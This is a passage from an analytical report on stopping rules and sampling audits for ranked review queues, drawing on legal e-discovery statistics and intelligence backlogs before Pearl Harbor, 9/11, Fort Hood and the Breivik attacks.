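When there are few relevant items, how much reviewers must read depends heavily on the ranking. If they find eight relevant items in the first 20 and none after that, they can stop at the 1,000-item minimum. If those eight are spread over the first 508, they must read about 9,400 more irrelevant items to reach the required ratio of 148, by which point they have read almost all of a 10,000-item queue. Cormack and Grossman tuned the thresholds on earlier collections, so the rule has worked before but isn't guaranteed to work on a new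 queue.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that labels on the items selected for review can't by themselves put any useful limit on how many relevant items lie outside the selection. To guarantee such a limit, someone has to label items chosen independently of the ranking.

### Waiting for a hidden sample

In Cormack and Grossman's target-set method, one team reads randomly chosen items before the review begins, until it has found ten relevant ones. These ten are the target set. A second team, which doesn't know which items are in the set, then works down the ranked queue and stops once it has found all ten.

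Suppose the second team has reached a recall of r. Each target has a probability r of being among the items already read, so:

P(all ten found) = r¹⁰

A review with 90% recall would have a 35% chance of finding all ten targets. The chance falls to 11% at 80% recall and 4.9% at 74%. Cormack and Grossman used a more cautious approximation and claimed only 70% recall with 95% confidence. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) showed in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* that finding all ten targets supports a claim of about 74% at the same confidence.

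The guarantee holds however bad the ranking is, because a bad ranking only delays the tenth target. But the first team has to read about 10 × (collection size ÷ number of relevant items) items to assemble the set. If 1% of items are relevant, that is about 1,000 items. And if the first team wrongly labels even one irrelevant item as a target, the second may have to read nearly the whole collection to reach it.

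Lewis and colleagues generalized the method so that reviewers can choose the recall target and the sample size. For a sample of r relevant items (r is now a count), a recall target t and 95% confidence, reviewers stop at the jth sample item they find, where j is the smallest number that satisfies:

Σ (from k = 0 to j − 1) C(r, k) tᵏ (1 − t)ʳ⁻ᵏ ≥ 0.95

C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from r. The sum is the probability that reviewers have found fewer than j of the sample items when recall reaches t. If that probability is at least 95%, waiting for the jth item will almost always take them past the target. For 80% recall, the formula gives:

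| Relevant items in the sample | Stop after finding |
|---|---|
| 14 | 14 (100%) |
| 22 | 21 (95%) |
| 30 | 28 (93%) |
| 158 | 135 (85%) |
| 457 | 380 (83%) |

Reviewers who check repeatedly, and stop the first time they have found 80% of the sample, tend to stop when recall is higher in the sample than overall. In a simple case that Lewis and colleagues work through, stopping this way with a sample of ten and a target of 50% gives an average recall of only about 45%.

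Larger samples cost more to assemble but can save money overall, because reviewers can stop before they have found every item in the sample. For one category of news articles, the most expensive of 100 simulated reviews cost 14 times as much with a sample of 14 items as with a sample of 30.

### Testing what is left

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's rule draws the sample later. Reviewers follow the ranking until they seem to have found most of what they want, then read the remaining items in random order. Suppose they had found a relevant items before switching, with N items unread, and have since read n at random and found k more. If recall is still below the target t, the unread pile must have contained at least K relevant items at the switch, where K is the following number, rounded down:

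K = (a + k) ÷ t − a + 1

The reviewers then calculate the probability of finding k or fewer relevant items in n draws if the pile contained K. They use the hypergeometric distribution, which describes sampling without putting items back. If they have found none, the probability is roughly (1 − n ÷ N)ᴷ. They stop when the probability falls below 5%.

In one of the test collections, reviewers would reach 95% recall after finding 45 of the 47 relevant papers, with 5,029 papers still unread. To show that they had reached it, they would have to rule out that three or more of the unread papers were relevant. By the formula, they would have to read about 3,200 of them at random and find none relevant. In another collection, with 240 relevant papers, they would have to rule out 13 or more among 3,369 unread papers, which would take a random sample of only about 690.

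A bad ranking again increases the reading required but doesn't lower recall. The random version missed its 95% target in 3.3% of runs and saved 15% of the reading on average. A variant that treats the latest ranked items as if they were a random sample did slightly better on both counts. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen acknowledge that they didn't formally correct for repeating the test after every item, though simulations suggested this mattered little.

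### Recall and effort in comparative tests

Cormack and Grossman compared their methods on 555 search topics. Under their budget method, reviewers can't stop at the knee until they have read about as many extra items as a target set would require, though they read these in ranked order. The table shows two of the collections. Many topics in the first have thousands of relevant articles, while no topic in the second has more than 161 relevant documents among 528,256.

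| Collection | Method | Topics reaching 70% recall | Average recall | Average items read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters news | Target set | 96% | 88% | 83,412 |
| Reuters news | Knee | 99% | 94% | 60,645 |
| Reuters news | Budget | 99% | 94% | 70,601 |
| Rare topics | Target set | 89% | 94% | 169,907 |
| Rare topics | Knee | 100% | 100% | 7,575 |
| Rare topics | Budget | 100% | 100% | 162,673 |

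The 89% is odd because the proof guarantees 95%, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The knee's perfect recall on rare topics also needs a caveat. For large test collections like this one, assessors typically judge only documents that earlier search systems ranked highly, and count the rest as irrelevant. A recall of 100% may therefore mean only that the method found everything those systems had found, which would be weak evidence about items that every system ranks low.

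Later tests are less favorable to rules without guarantees. Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Me Now, 'Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, ran 15 stopping methods on 81 collections that people had screened in full. Only the hypergeometric test reliably met its recall target, but it stopped late. Müller-Hansen, one of the test's inventors, is on the team, but the code is public. The method from *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) estimates the total number of relevant items from the model's own scores. The version that allows for uncertainty stopped too early in some simulations and never stopped in about half.

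Repke and colleagues found that gain curves often have plateaus, where reviewers find nothing new for a while and then start making discoveries again. Most methods treated a plateau as the end. An intelligence queue could easily produce one if analysts finished the reports on one plot before the software learned to recognize a second.

Many reviewers don't report their stopping rule. Of 96 published evidence syntheses in which software excluded some records unread, 57 gave none, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis*.

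### Language models as reviewers

A language model can judge every document cheaply, so stopping early might seem unnecessary. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reanalyzed the law firm Redgrave's test of this approach on 45,004 documents from opioid litigation. Redgrave reported that a language-model tool found 88% of the relevant documents, compared with 64% for an older machine-learning process.

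The 64% counted only documents that junior reviewers had also approved, and those reviewers rejected 34% of what a senior expert considered relevant. When both tools needed the reviewers' approval, the older tool found 64% of the relevant documents and the language model found 59.5%. Without that requirement, they found 97% and 88%, although the older tool had selected three-quarters of the collection to reach 97%. A separate method that learned from 2,000 labels roughly matched the language model, but Cormack and Grossman developed that method themselves. The expert's sample contained only 73 relevant documents, so small differences mean little.

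The language-model tool sorted documents into a few categories, which left only two usable cut-offs and no principled way to choose between them. A manager with time for another thousand documents could not tell from the tool which to read next, because it did not rank documents within a category.

Newer models may not help much. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) tested eight and concluded that they weren't ready to replace human screeners and that the more expensive ones brought very limited advantages. The models mostly agreed with one another, so a second model might catch little of what the first missed.

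### A queue that never closes

According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), the reliability of legal document review is measurable because the set of documents is fixed, people can establish the right answer for a sample at reasonable cost, and the standard is itself a rate. Intelligence queues often have none of these features.

New items keep arriving, so a target set drawn from Monday's tips provides no guarantee for Tuesday's. Lewis and colleagues leave collections that grow during the review to future work. An agency could draw a new set each day, but if 1% of the FBI's 4,300 daily tips were real threats, finding ten would require reviewing about 1,000 random tips, almost a quarter of the day's intake. If 0.1% were real, the day's tips would contain only about four. The agency could pool a month of tips and assume that next month's threats will be similar, but that assumption fails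 for novel threats.

Reassuring figures can also be misleading when relevant items are rare. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give the example of a collection in which 1% of items are relevant, and an audit shows that the missed relevant items make up no more than 0.5% of the collection. Recall could still be as low as 50%.

Judging relevance is also harder for intelligence analysts. A lawyer can usually decide whether a document concerns a contract by reading it, while an analyst may read a true warning and find it implausible. All these rules measure recall against what reviewers label relevant, so a warning that any reviewer would dismiss doesn't count as missed. The labels also go out of date. After an attack of a new kind, tips that analysts rightly set aside under the old priorities may matter, and the agency would have to draw a new sample using the new definition of relevance.

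A target recall rate suits a lawsuit because a party that has to produce 80% of the relevant documents has met its obligation when it does so, but an intelligence agency can't offset one missed attack with four successful warnings. Some researchers have proposed dropping recall targets. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) proposes stopping when the evidence is sufficient for the decision, and *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) takes account of the decision-maker's costs and attitude to risk. These approaches could suit an analyst with a single question to answer, but they help less on a tip line, where reading the first 500 tips gives little indication of whether the next caller is telling the truth.

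Recall also gives every relevant item equal weight, so a review can reach 95% while missing every example of a new kind of threat. Suppose one relevant item in 20 is novel and the software ranks all the novel ones last. A target set of ten has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of containing no novel item, and analysts can then stop before opening one. Otherwise, they have to read nearly the entire queue to reach the last target. They would then find the new threat, but few agencies could read that much every day.

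## Warnings left in low-priority backlogs before attacks

After several attacks, official inquiries found relevant material that an agency had collected but hadn't yet read or acted on. These cases can show the harm a cut-off may cause. But in each case people and staffing determined what waited, not machine scores, so they provide no evidence about how software influences analysts' judgment.

### Consular messages before Pearl Harbor

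In 1941, US Army and Navy codebreakers could read much of Japan's diplomatic traffic. In late September, Japan's foreign ministry asked its consul-general in Honolulu, Nagao Kita, to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report on the ships in each. The codebreakers translated the request on October 9, about two months before the attack on December 7.

According to *Naval Intelligence and Events Preliminary to the Attack*, part of the Navy's Hewitt Inquiry, Washington didn't send its translated Japanese intercepts to Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet from Hawaii, before the attack on Pearl Harbor. It did use the intercepts to write some of its messages to him. Officials guarded them closely because Japan would have changed its codes if it had learned that Americans were reading them.

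Other consular messages were not translated until after the attack. On December 2, Tokyo asked Kita whether there were balloons over Pearl Harbor and whether nets protected the warships. An Army station in Hawaii intercepted the request, but it reached Washington only after the attack, and translators finished it on December 30. Kita replied on December 6 that there was a good opportunity for a surprise attack, and translators finished that message on December 8. The translators were short of staff and worked first on the cipher that Tokyo used with its main embassies, leaving lower-grade consular codes for later.

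Kita's reply would have seemed alarming to someone reading it on December 6, but Washington would have had less than a day to translate it, warn Hawaii and get the fleet ready. The December 2 request allowed more time but was less explicit. Reading the messages sooner could plausibly have reduced the losses, but only if someone had also made an exception to the practice of keeping intercepts from Kimmel.

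### Two intercepts from September 10, 2001

On September 10, 2001, the NSA intercepted two Arabic messages that it didn't translate until September 12, the day after al-Qaeda attacked New York and Washington. CBS News quoted them as "tomorrow is zero hour" and "the match begins tomorrow". According to Buncombe's *US intercepted al-Qa'ida warning on 10 September* (2002), the speakers were al-Qaeda associates in Afghanistan and Saudi Arabia, and the agency considered the messages "high priority" but not "top priority". The messages therefore waited about two days despite being fairly near the front of the queue.

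In his *Statement for the Record* (2002) to Congress, Michael Hayden, then the NSA's director, attributed the delay to processing. He said the wait for a recording can depend on its language, whether a machine can identify that language, and whether staff start with the oldest material or the newest. He also asked whether the processing order changed at 8:46 a.m. on September 11, when the first plane hit. If it did, the attack may have moved the two messages forward, and on an ordinary day they might have waited longer.

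Translating the messages on September 10 would probably have changed little. They gave no place or method, and Hayden testified that the NSA had reported more than 30 warnings of something imminent that summer, none of which matched an attack. The callers could also have been discussing the assassination of Ahmad Shah Massoud, the leader of Afghanistan's Northern Alliance, on September 9. An official quoted by Police1 said the messages looked dramatic in hindsight but asked what anyone could have done with them at the time.

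The agencies had more useful information about two of the hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, but critical parts of it "lay dormant" for as long as eighteen months, according to the House and Senate intelligence committees' *Joint Inquiry into Intelligence Community Activities Before and After the Terrorist Attacks* (2002). By late 2000, the CIA had information that al-Mihdhar held a US visa and that al-Hazmi had traveled to Los Angeles, but it hadn't put either man on a watchlist or told the FBI that two suspected terrorists could be in the country. Both men had many contacts with an FBI informant in California.

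In 2000, the agencies also learned that a man called "Khaled" had been in touch with a suspected terrorist site in the Middle East, but they didn't know where he was. They left some of this information out of their reports because they judged it unrelated to terrorism. They determined only after the attacks that "Khaled" was al-Mihdhar and had been living in the United States.

Acting sooner on the two men could plausibly have disrupted the plot, because the CIA had their names and an obvious step to take. But staff had already read much of this material, so more reading alone wouldn't have fixed the main failure, which was that they didn't pass it on.

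### The FBI's unreviewed recordings

The Justice Department's inspector general, Glenn Fine, published audits of the FBI's foreign-language backlog in 2004, 2005 and 2009. According to his first set of figures, reported by the Washington Times (2004), the FBI had left unreviewed more than 123,000 hours of audio recorded since September 11 in languages commonly associated with counterterrorism, such as Arabic and Pashto, and more than 370,000 hours in languages associated with counterintelligence. The summary reprinted in Middle East Quarterly attributed earlier backlogs to severe shortages of linguists. The FBI had increased its linguists from 883 in 2001 to 1,214 by April 2004, but still couldn't keep up.

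The FBI sometimes failed to review even high-priority material within the 24 hours its policy required, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's 2005 report, *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Translation Program Follow-Up*.

By the 2009 audit, the FBI hadn't listened to 1.2 million of the 4.8 million hours of audio it had collected, according to Privacy SOS. About 1.1 million of the unreviewed hours concerned counterintelligence and 47,000 concerned counterterrorism. The audio for these two kinds of investigation dated from 2003 to 2008, according to Talking Points Memo's *IG Report*. The FBI also hadn't reviewed 14.2 million of 46 million electronic files, or 31%, although it had read all 4.8 million pages of text it collected between 2006 and 2008.

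The 2004 figure of 123,000 hours counts everything in certain languages, while the 2009 figure of 47,000 hours counts recordings from counterterrorism investigations. The drop therefore doesn't show that the counterterrorism backlog shrank.

The FBI's records made the size of the backlog hard to establish. The bureau defined backlog as any unreviewed material, but its quarterly surveys didn't specifically report it, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General. Field offices instead listed what they had collected, forwarded, received and reviewed, so an estimate based on those figures could count a recording twice if one office collected it and another received it. In 2009, the FBI said it was working to reduce the backlog and recruit more linguists, according to the Benton Institute's *FBI Slow to Review Intercepted Communications*.

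Listening to 1.2 million hours would take one person about 600 working years. Counterterrorism recordings made up 47,000 of those hours, or about 39 hours (one working week) for each of the 1,214 linguists the FBI had in 2004. Translation takes longer than listening, though, and most linguists wouldn't know the language of a given recording. The FBI had missed its hiring goals in 12 of 14 critical languages, so even an important recording could wait because of its language.

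Even a linguist who reached the right recording might not recognize a warning. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General noted that speakers may use coded words because they suspect someone is monitoring them.

### Nidal Hasan's messages to Anwar al-Awlaki

On November 5, 2009, Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas. Between December 2008 and June 2009, he had sent 16 messages to Anwar al-Awlaki, a radical cleric in Yemen whom the FBI was investigating, and al-Awlaki had replied twice. The FBI's director asked William Webster, a former head of the FBI and the CIA, to investigate. The Webster Commission found that FBI staff had reviewed all 18 messages, but that a request to look into Hasan had been left waiting.

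An agent and an analyst in San Diego reviewed everything that the al-Awlaki investigation collected. By the day of the attack they had read 29,041 documents, an average of 70 to 75 per working day and at times more than 130. The agent spent about three hours a day on the review, and the analyst spent about 40% of his time on the investigation. That left at most about five minutes per document on an average day if they divided the work, or half that if both read everything, as they intended. They also had to decide whether each document was pertinent, needed translation or might be covered by attorney-client privilege.

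In his first message, Hasan asked whether al-Awlaki would consider Muslim soldiers who died attacking fellow American soldiers to be martyrs. The San Diego staff recognized this as a possible threat. The agent dismissed Hasan's second message, about Iran and Muslim unity, as not of interest. A few days later, while searching for a reply to the first message, the agent came across the second again and put both in a lead, a request for another office to investigate.

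He sent the lead to the Washington field office, near where Hasan worked, and marked it "routine" because the messages contained no overt threat. The FBI's faster categories were for matters that needed action within 24 hours. The lead was also "discretionary", which let the Washington office decide whether to act and how.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 17, 2008 | Hasan sends his first message |
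| January 7, 2009 | San Diego sends the lead to Washington |
| February 25 | A Washington supervisor reads the lead and assigns it to an officer |
| May 27 | The officer reads it and finishes his assessment within four hours |
| June 16 | Hasan sends his last message |
| November 5 | Hasan attacks Fort Hood |

The officer read the lead on the last day informal FBI policy allowed for finishing it. He found Army records praising Hasan's research on Islam and military service, decided that the messages were part of that research, and concluded that Hasan wasn't involved in terrorism. In his response, he described the messages as unanswered, but al-Awlaki had replied twice in February, and Hasan had written at least eleven more times since San Diego sent the lead. The officer hadn't searched the database that held the messages, and later said he hadn't known it existed.

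The San Diego agent thought the assessment was "slim", but each office believed the other was responsible for Hasan. The San Diego office kept reading Hasan's messages without connecting them to the lead. In one, he wrote that an argument for suicide bombing seemed to make sense to him.

The delay in reading the lead may have done less harm than the failure to search for Hasan's other messages. If the officer had read the lead in January, he would have had only two messages to judge. By May, a search could have found many more, and the Washington supervisor told the Commission that his office would have opened a preliminary investigation if he had seen them all. But a search might have found only some of them. When the Commission's staff searched the full text of the database for Hasan's e-mail address, they found nine of the 18 messages, while a different type of search found all 18.

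The wait probably did some harm too. The Commission thought it may have led to a rushed assessment and made San Diego less likely to connect the later messages with the lead. It is much less certain that a preliminary investigation would have stopped Hasan. The Commission found that monitoring his e-mail in the weeks before the shooting wouldn't have produced actionable evidence of violence, and it declined to speculate about what different decisions would have achieved.

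This case partly supports ranking, since the Commission warned that without clear policies, offices might handle routine leads in the order they arrived instead of by importance. But a system that scored each message separately could have the same difficulty as San Diego, where Hasan's second message seemed worth passing on only when the agent read it alongside the first.

### The customs list that named Anders Breivik

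On July 22, 2011, Anders Breivik killed 77 people in Norway by bombing government offices in Oslo and then shooting people at a youth camp on the island of Utøya. Norway's 22 July Commission's *Introduction with conclusions* describes an attack that few Norwegians had imagined possible.

Norway's customs directorate sent the police security service, PST, a list of a few dozen people, including Breivik, who had bought from a chemicals supplier in Poland. The list came from Global Shield, an international program that tracks chemicals used in making bombs. PST left the list unprocessed, although its own evaluation dates the customs report to December 3, more than seven months before the attacks.

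*Attacks could have been prevented* (newsinenglish.no, 2011) bases its headline on a confidential US customs report, which suggested that better coordination between Norway's police and customs could have prevented the attacks. According to the article, PST could have registered the information on Breivik if it had made this a priority.

Norway's official inquiry, the 22 July Commission, concluded that better routines and a "broader focus" could have alerted the security service, PST, to Breivik, but that it had no basis for stating that PST could or should have prevented the attacks (newsinenglish.no, 2012).

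At half a day per name, one person could have checked the 40 names on the list in only about four weeks. This could plausibly have brought Breivik to PST's attention. But buying a small amount of a legal chemical is weak evidence of a plot, and PST would have needed to find something else before it could act.

### Signals that look clear only afterwards

Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian who worked with the RAND Corporation, made the best-known argument against treating such material as an obvious warning. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), she argued that signs of the attack arrived amid "noise", information that was irrelevant or pointed elsewhere, and that signs and noise are easy to tell apart only after the event. For example, Tokyo also wanted reports on ships in Manila and Panama, so its interest in Honolulu stood out less in 1941 than it does now.

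After an attack, investigators know which name to search for. The 18 messages between Hasan and al-Awlaki made up about one in 440 of the documents that the San Diego staff reviewed during the period of their correspondence. After the shooting, an investigator could find those messages by searching for Hasan's email address.

The hindsight objection largely holds for the September 10 intercepts, which resembled dozens of earlier warnings that had come to nothing. It is much weaker in Hasan's case, because investigators in San Diego had singled him out ten months before the shooting and already had his name and address. The Webster Commission also tried to avoid hindsight by judging staff on what they knew or could have found out at the time. The objection also doesn't excuse the handling of al-Mihdhar and al-Hazmi, since Hayden confirmed that in early 2000 the NSA knew of their links to al-Qaeda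 and told other agencies.

Breivik's case falls in between, because customs officials had narrowed the search to a short list but nobody had singled him out. For Pearl Harbor, the objection applies well to the September request about ships but poorly to Kita's reply of December 6, which mentioned a surprise attack.

### Backlogs that no attack followed

Nearly all of these cases came to light because an attack happened. Inquiries rarely examine backlogs that were not followed by an attack, though these may contain many items that looked just as worrying.

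Suppose the FBI receives 1,000 leads a year like the one about Hasan, and the subject of one of them goes on to commit an attack. An inquiry would study that lead in detail, and its readers might conclude that such leads are urgent, even though the other 999 subjects commit no attack. Assessing every lead for four hours, as Washington did with Hasan, would take 4,000 hours a year, or about two full-time staff. Assessing each one for 50 hours would take 25 staff. If these longer assessments had a 30% chance of stopping the attacker, the FBI would spend about 83 years of staff time and investigate thousands of harmless people for each attack it prevented.

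That might still be worth it, depending on how many similar leads there were. An inquiry that follows one attacker's file backward can't provide that number.

Selection can also hide the benefits of reading a backlog. When an officer opens an old lead in time and stops a plot, there is no attack to investigate, and the public may never learn that the lead had been waiting. The known cases therefore can't show how often low-priority material matters.

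An inquiry into a machine-ranked queue would face the same two problems. It would also need the score each item had when it arrived, because a model updated with data from the attack might rank the same item much higher.

The FBI's unreviewed audio is less affected by selection bias, because the inspector general was auditing a translation program rather than tracing the history of one attack. But the 47,000 hours of counterterrorism recordings could contain dozens of warnings or none, and someone would have to listen to a random sample to find out.

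## Measuring what the queue misses by sampling the unread material

An agency can estimate how much it has missed by drawing a random sample from the unread pile and having people read it. Lawyers call this an elusion test, because it estimates elusion, the share of the unread pile that is relevant. If the pile holds N items and readers find r relevant ones in a sample of n, then:

estimated elusion = r ÷ n

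estimated number missed = N × r ÷ n

estimated recall = relevant items found by the review ÷ (relevant items found by the review + estimated number missed)

ACEDS, a professional association for legal document specialists, works through an example in *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*. Reviewers read 1,078 discarded documents and find three relevant ones, so estimated elusion, the share of discarded documents that are relevant, is 0.28%. The example's other figures imply that the discard pile holds about 100,000 documents and that about 4,000 relevant ones had already been found. At that rate, the pile contains about 278 missed relevant documents, and recall is about 93%.

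Another random sample might have contained one relevant document, or seven. The exact 95% confidence interval for elusion runs from L to U, where:

P(r or more relevant items in the sample, if elusion is L) = 2.5%

P(r or fewer relevant items in the sample, if elusion is U) = 2.5%

Here L is 0.06% and U is 0.81%, so the reviewers have missed between 60 and 810 documents, and recall is between 83% and 99%.

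Recall estimates can be badly misleading without a confidence interval. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, describes a search that retrieves 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, for a true recall of 25%. The other 3,000 are scattered among 100,000 unretrieved documents. Recall estimates based on samples of 100 documents from each group average 31%. About one time in 20 (0.97¹⁰⁰), the unretrieved sample contains nothing relevant, so estimated recall is 100%. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own searches have an incentive to keep the sample small, since a small one is less likely to turn up a miss.

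### What a clean sample rules out

If a sample of n items contains nothing relevant, the 95% upper bound on elusion is about 3 ÷ n, a result known as the rule of three. It comes from setting (1 − e)ⁿ, the approximate chance of drawing no relevant items when elusion is e, to 5% and solving for e. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

Suppose analysts read 3,000 items from a pile of one million and find nothing. Elusion could still be 0.1%, which would leave 1,000 relevant items. If only 10 remain, the sample has about a 3% chance of containing any of them. Analysts would have to read about 259,000 items to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of the ten.

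The bound on recall can be even less reassuring. In the earlier example of 10,000 items, analysts found eight of the ten relevant ones and left 9,492 items unread. A random sample of 500 unread items would have a 90% chance of including neither of the missing two. But finding no relevant items in the sample would be compatible with up to 57 misses, so the analysts could claim only that recall was at least 12%.

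*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) similarly concludes that the sample sizes lawyers often use, such as 385 or even 2,400 documents, may reveal a major failure but can't guarantee success. Those sizes give margins of error of 5 and 2 percentage points, which are far too wide when elusion is a fraction of 1%.

Sampling is still useful for revealing a major failure. If a software fault pushed so many threats below the cut-off that they made up 1% of the unread material, a sample of 3,000 items would contain about 30 of them.

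### Reading more where misses are likely

A team can often learn more from the same 3,000 reads by concentrating on items just below the cut-off. It divides the pile into groups, samples each at random, and scales up each result separately:

estimated number missed = Σ (items in group × relevant items in its sample ÷ items sampled from it)

In this invented example, the team splits its reads evenly between two groups:

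| Part of the pile | Items | Read | Relevant | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the cut-off | 50,000 | 1,500 | 6 | 200 |
| Everything else | 950,000 | 1,500 | 0 | 0 (upper bound about 1,900) |

Scaling up the groups separately is essential, because treating the 3,000 reads as one random sample would give an estimate of 2,000 misses, ten times too many.

The estimate is unbiased however bad the scores are, as long as every item had a known, nonzero chance of selection. But it is more precise only if items near the cut-off are more likely to matter, which may not be true of novel threats. An ordinary random sample would have put about 2,850 of the 3,000 reads in the lower group, and finding nothing relevant there would have set an upper limit of about 1,000 misses. Concentrating the reads near the cut-off nearly doubles that limit. Li and Kanoulas (2020), in *When to Stop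 Reviewing in Technology-Assisted Reviews*, developed a version that changes the sampling probabilities as the review proceeds but keeps the estimate unbiased.

An agency can also sample each source or language separately. If 10,000 of the million items are in Pashto, a random sample of 3,000 will include only about 30 of them, and even if none of those 30 is relevant, the agency could still have missed about 1,000 Pashto items. Reading 300 Pashto items and finding nothing would lower that limit to about 100. The agency needs enough linguists to do this, and it helps only if the groups the agency chose happen to separate the threat from everything else.

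### A second model or a second reader

Random reading is an inefficient way to find very rare items. An agency could instead have a second model re-rank the unread pile and ask analysts to read its top 500. Any threat they find is one the first model missed, but finding none doesn't put an upper limit on how many remain.

The approach assumes that the two models fail on different items, but a second model trained on the same call records would probably also give a low rank to the courier who stays home.

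Capture-recapture can turn the overlap between two searches into an estimate of what both missed. Ecologists use it to count animals by marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. For two reviewers who search the same material:

estimated total = (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both

Suppose reviewer A finds 40 relevant items, reviewer B finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. B found half of A's items, so B presumably found half of all the relevant items, which puts the total at about 60. Together they found 50 different items, so they both missed about 10.

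This assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every relevant item is equally easy to find. A ranked queue undermines both assumptions. Two analysts who start at the top will tend to find the same items, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If there were also 40 novel warnings that both analysts would always dismiss, their counts would not change, and they would still estimate 60 when the true total was 100.

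Chao's estimator allows for some items being harder to find than others. When several reviewers search the same material, it estimates the number that all of them missed as:

(items found by exactly one reviewer)² ÷ (2 × items found by exactly two)

If 12 items are found once and 6 are found twice, Chao's estimator gives 12 as the number of items not found at all. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) reports good results in simulated document reviews. But the estimate is best treated as a minimum, because an item that nobody would recognize affects neither count.

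### Planting test items

When an agency plants test threats, it chooses how many there are to find. If it plants 100 and analysts catch 80, recall on the planted items is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 87%. The test covers every step of detection, from scoring to judgment, and it works no matter how rare real threats are.

Using planted items to estimate what the queue misses assumes that the software and the analysts treat them like real ones, and that the mix of planted items resembles the mix of real threats. The second assumption is hard to defend for novel threats. If designers picture couriers as frequent travelers, they will plant frequent travelers, and analysts could find every planted item while missing every courier who stays home. Planting old cases that surprised the agency would depend less on the designers' imagination, but would leave out surprises that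 the agency never discovered.

A random sample can include a threat that nobody imagined. The person reading it still has to recognize it, though.

### Readers who expect nothing

Readers who know that a sample came from the unread pile have good reason to expect its items to be harmless, and after reading a thousand that are, they may be skimming. If they recognize only half of the relevant items in the sample, the estimated number of misses will on average be half the true number.

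*Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information*, issued by US magistrate judge Jeffrey Gilbert (2018) in an antitrust case about chicken prices, set out a way to reduce this problem. A party that used software to exclude documents had to mix together 500 documents that its reviewers had marked relevant, 500 that they had read and rejected, and 2,000 that nobody had read. An expert then judged all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from or how anyone had labeled it.

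With invented results, the calculation looks like this:

| Pile | Documents | Sampled | Expert calls relevant | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | 10,000 | 500 | 450 | 9,000 |
| Read and rejected | 40,000 | 500 | 10 | 800 |
| Never read | 950,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 950 |

Estimated recall is 9,000 ÷ (9,000 + 800 + 950), or 84%. Someone who sampled only the unread pile and trusted the reviewers' labels would get 10,000 ÷ 10,950, or 91%. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns against this kind of overestimate. The 84% is also rough because finding two relevant documents in a sample of 2,000 is compatible with about 115 to 3,430 in the unread pile. With that uncertainty alone, recall could be between 68% and 91%.

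Gilbert's order describes recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but doesn't treat the number as decisive. The parties also have to consider whether the missed documents are new and important or duplicate what they already have. The same check would suit an agency worried about novel threats.

Mixing can't hide every item's rank, because an explicit bomb threat obviously came from near the top. Readers also sometimes mistake harmless items for relevant ones. If they do this with one harmless item in 1,000, a pile of a million harmless items will appear to contain 1,000 relevant ones, so someone should check each apparent find in the sample before the agency uses it to estimate the total.

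### Audits in lawsuits and at a bank

Organizations may be reluctant to run these tests. In a dispute over the price of a drug, the plaintiffs asked for a random sample, large enough for a 2-point margin of error, of the documents the drug company's keyword searches would leave out. The company objected to the cost. In *Order Establishing Production Protocol for Electronically Stored Information* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois found no evidence that the cost would be unreasonable and judged the sample appropriate. The court also remarked that lawyers would often rather not know what they had missed.

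Biomet, a maker of hip implants, used keywords to cut 19.5 million documents to 3.9 million before its software learned to pick out relevant ones. It also took a random sample of the unselected documents. The sample indicated that 0.55 to 1.33% of them were relevant, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana's April 2013 *Order Regarding Discovery of ESI*. If "unselected" refers to the 15.6 million documents that the keywords excluded, the keywords missed between 86,000 and 207,000 relevant documents.

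The court said Biomet might still find a "comparatively modest" number of relevant documents, and it didn't make the company start again, which would have cost at least a million dollars. But Biomet's sampling implied that 1.37 to 2.47% of the whole collection was relevant. If we use the middle of both ranges, the keywords missed about 39% of the relevant documents. Many of those may have been duplicates, since more than a third of the documents that passed the keyword search were duplicates. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2013) criticized the court for accepting measurements of precision in place of recall.

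U.S. Bank's software flagged suspicious transactions, but the bank capped the number of alerts that its roughly 30 investigators would receive. From 2007, it tested the cap by having investigators review samples of transactions from just below the cut-off, but it later stopped the test. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, reported in its *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) that in the year to November 2011, an average of 50% of the sampled transactions led the bank to file a suspicious activity report with the government.

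Some employees wanted to lower the cut-off. The bank ended the testing in April 2012 instead, and FinCEN concluded that it did so because the tests kept revealing the problem. A later review, mostly covering six-month periods in 2013 and 2014, led to 1,528 late reports on more than $318 million in transactions.

The 50% hit rate just below the cut-off is strong evidence that the cut-off was too high. The rate doesn't apply to the whole unread pile, because the bank sampled only the alerts most likely to matter, and a suspicious activity report doesn't prove that anyone committed a crime. An intelligence agency with a fixed number of analysts could face the same temptation to stop testing, since an inquiry could later ask about any miss it documents.

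### Checks by police and security agencies

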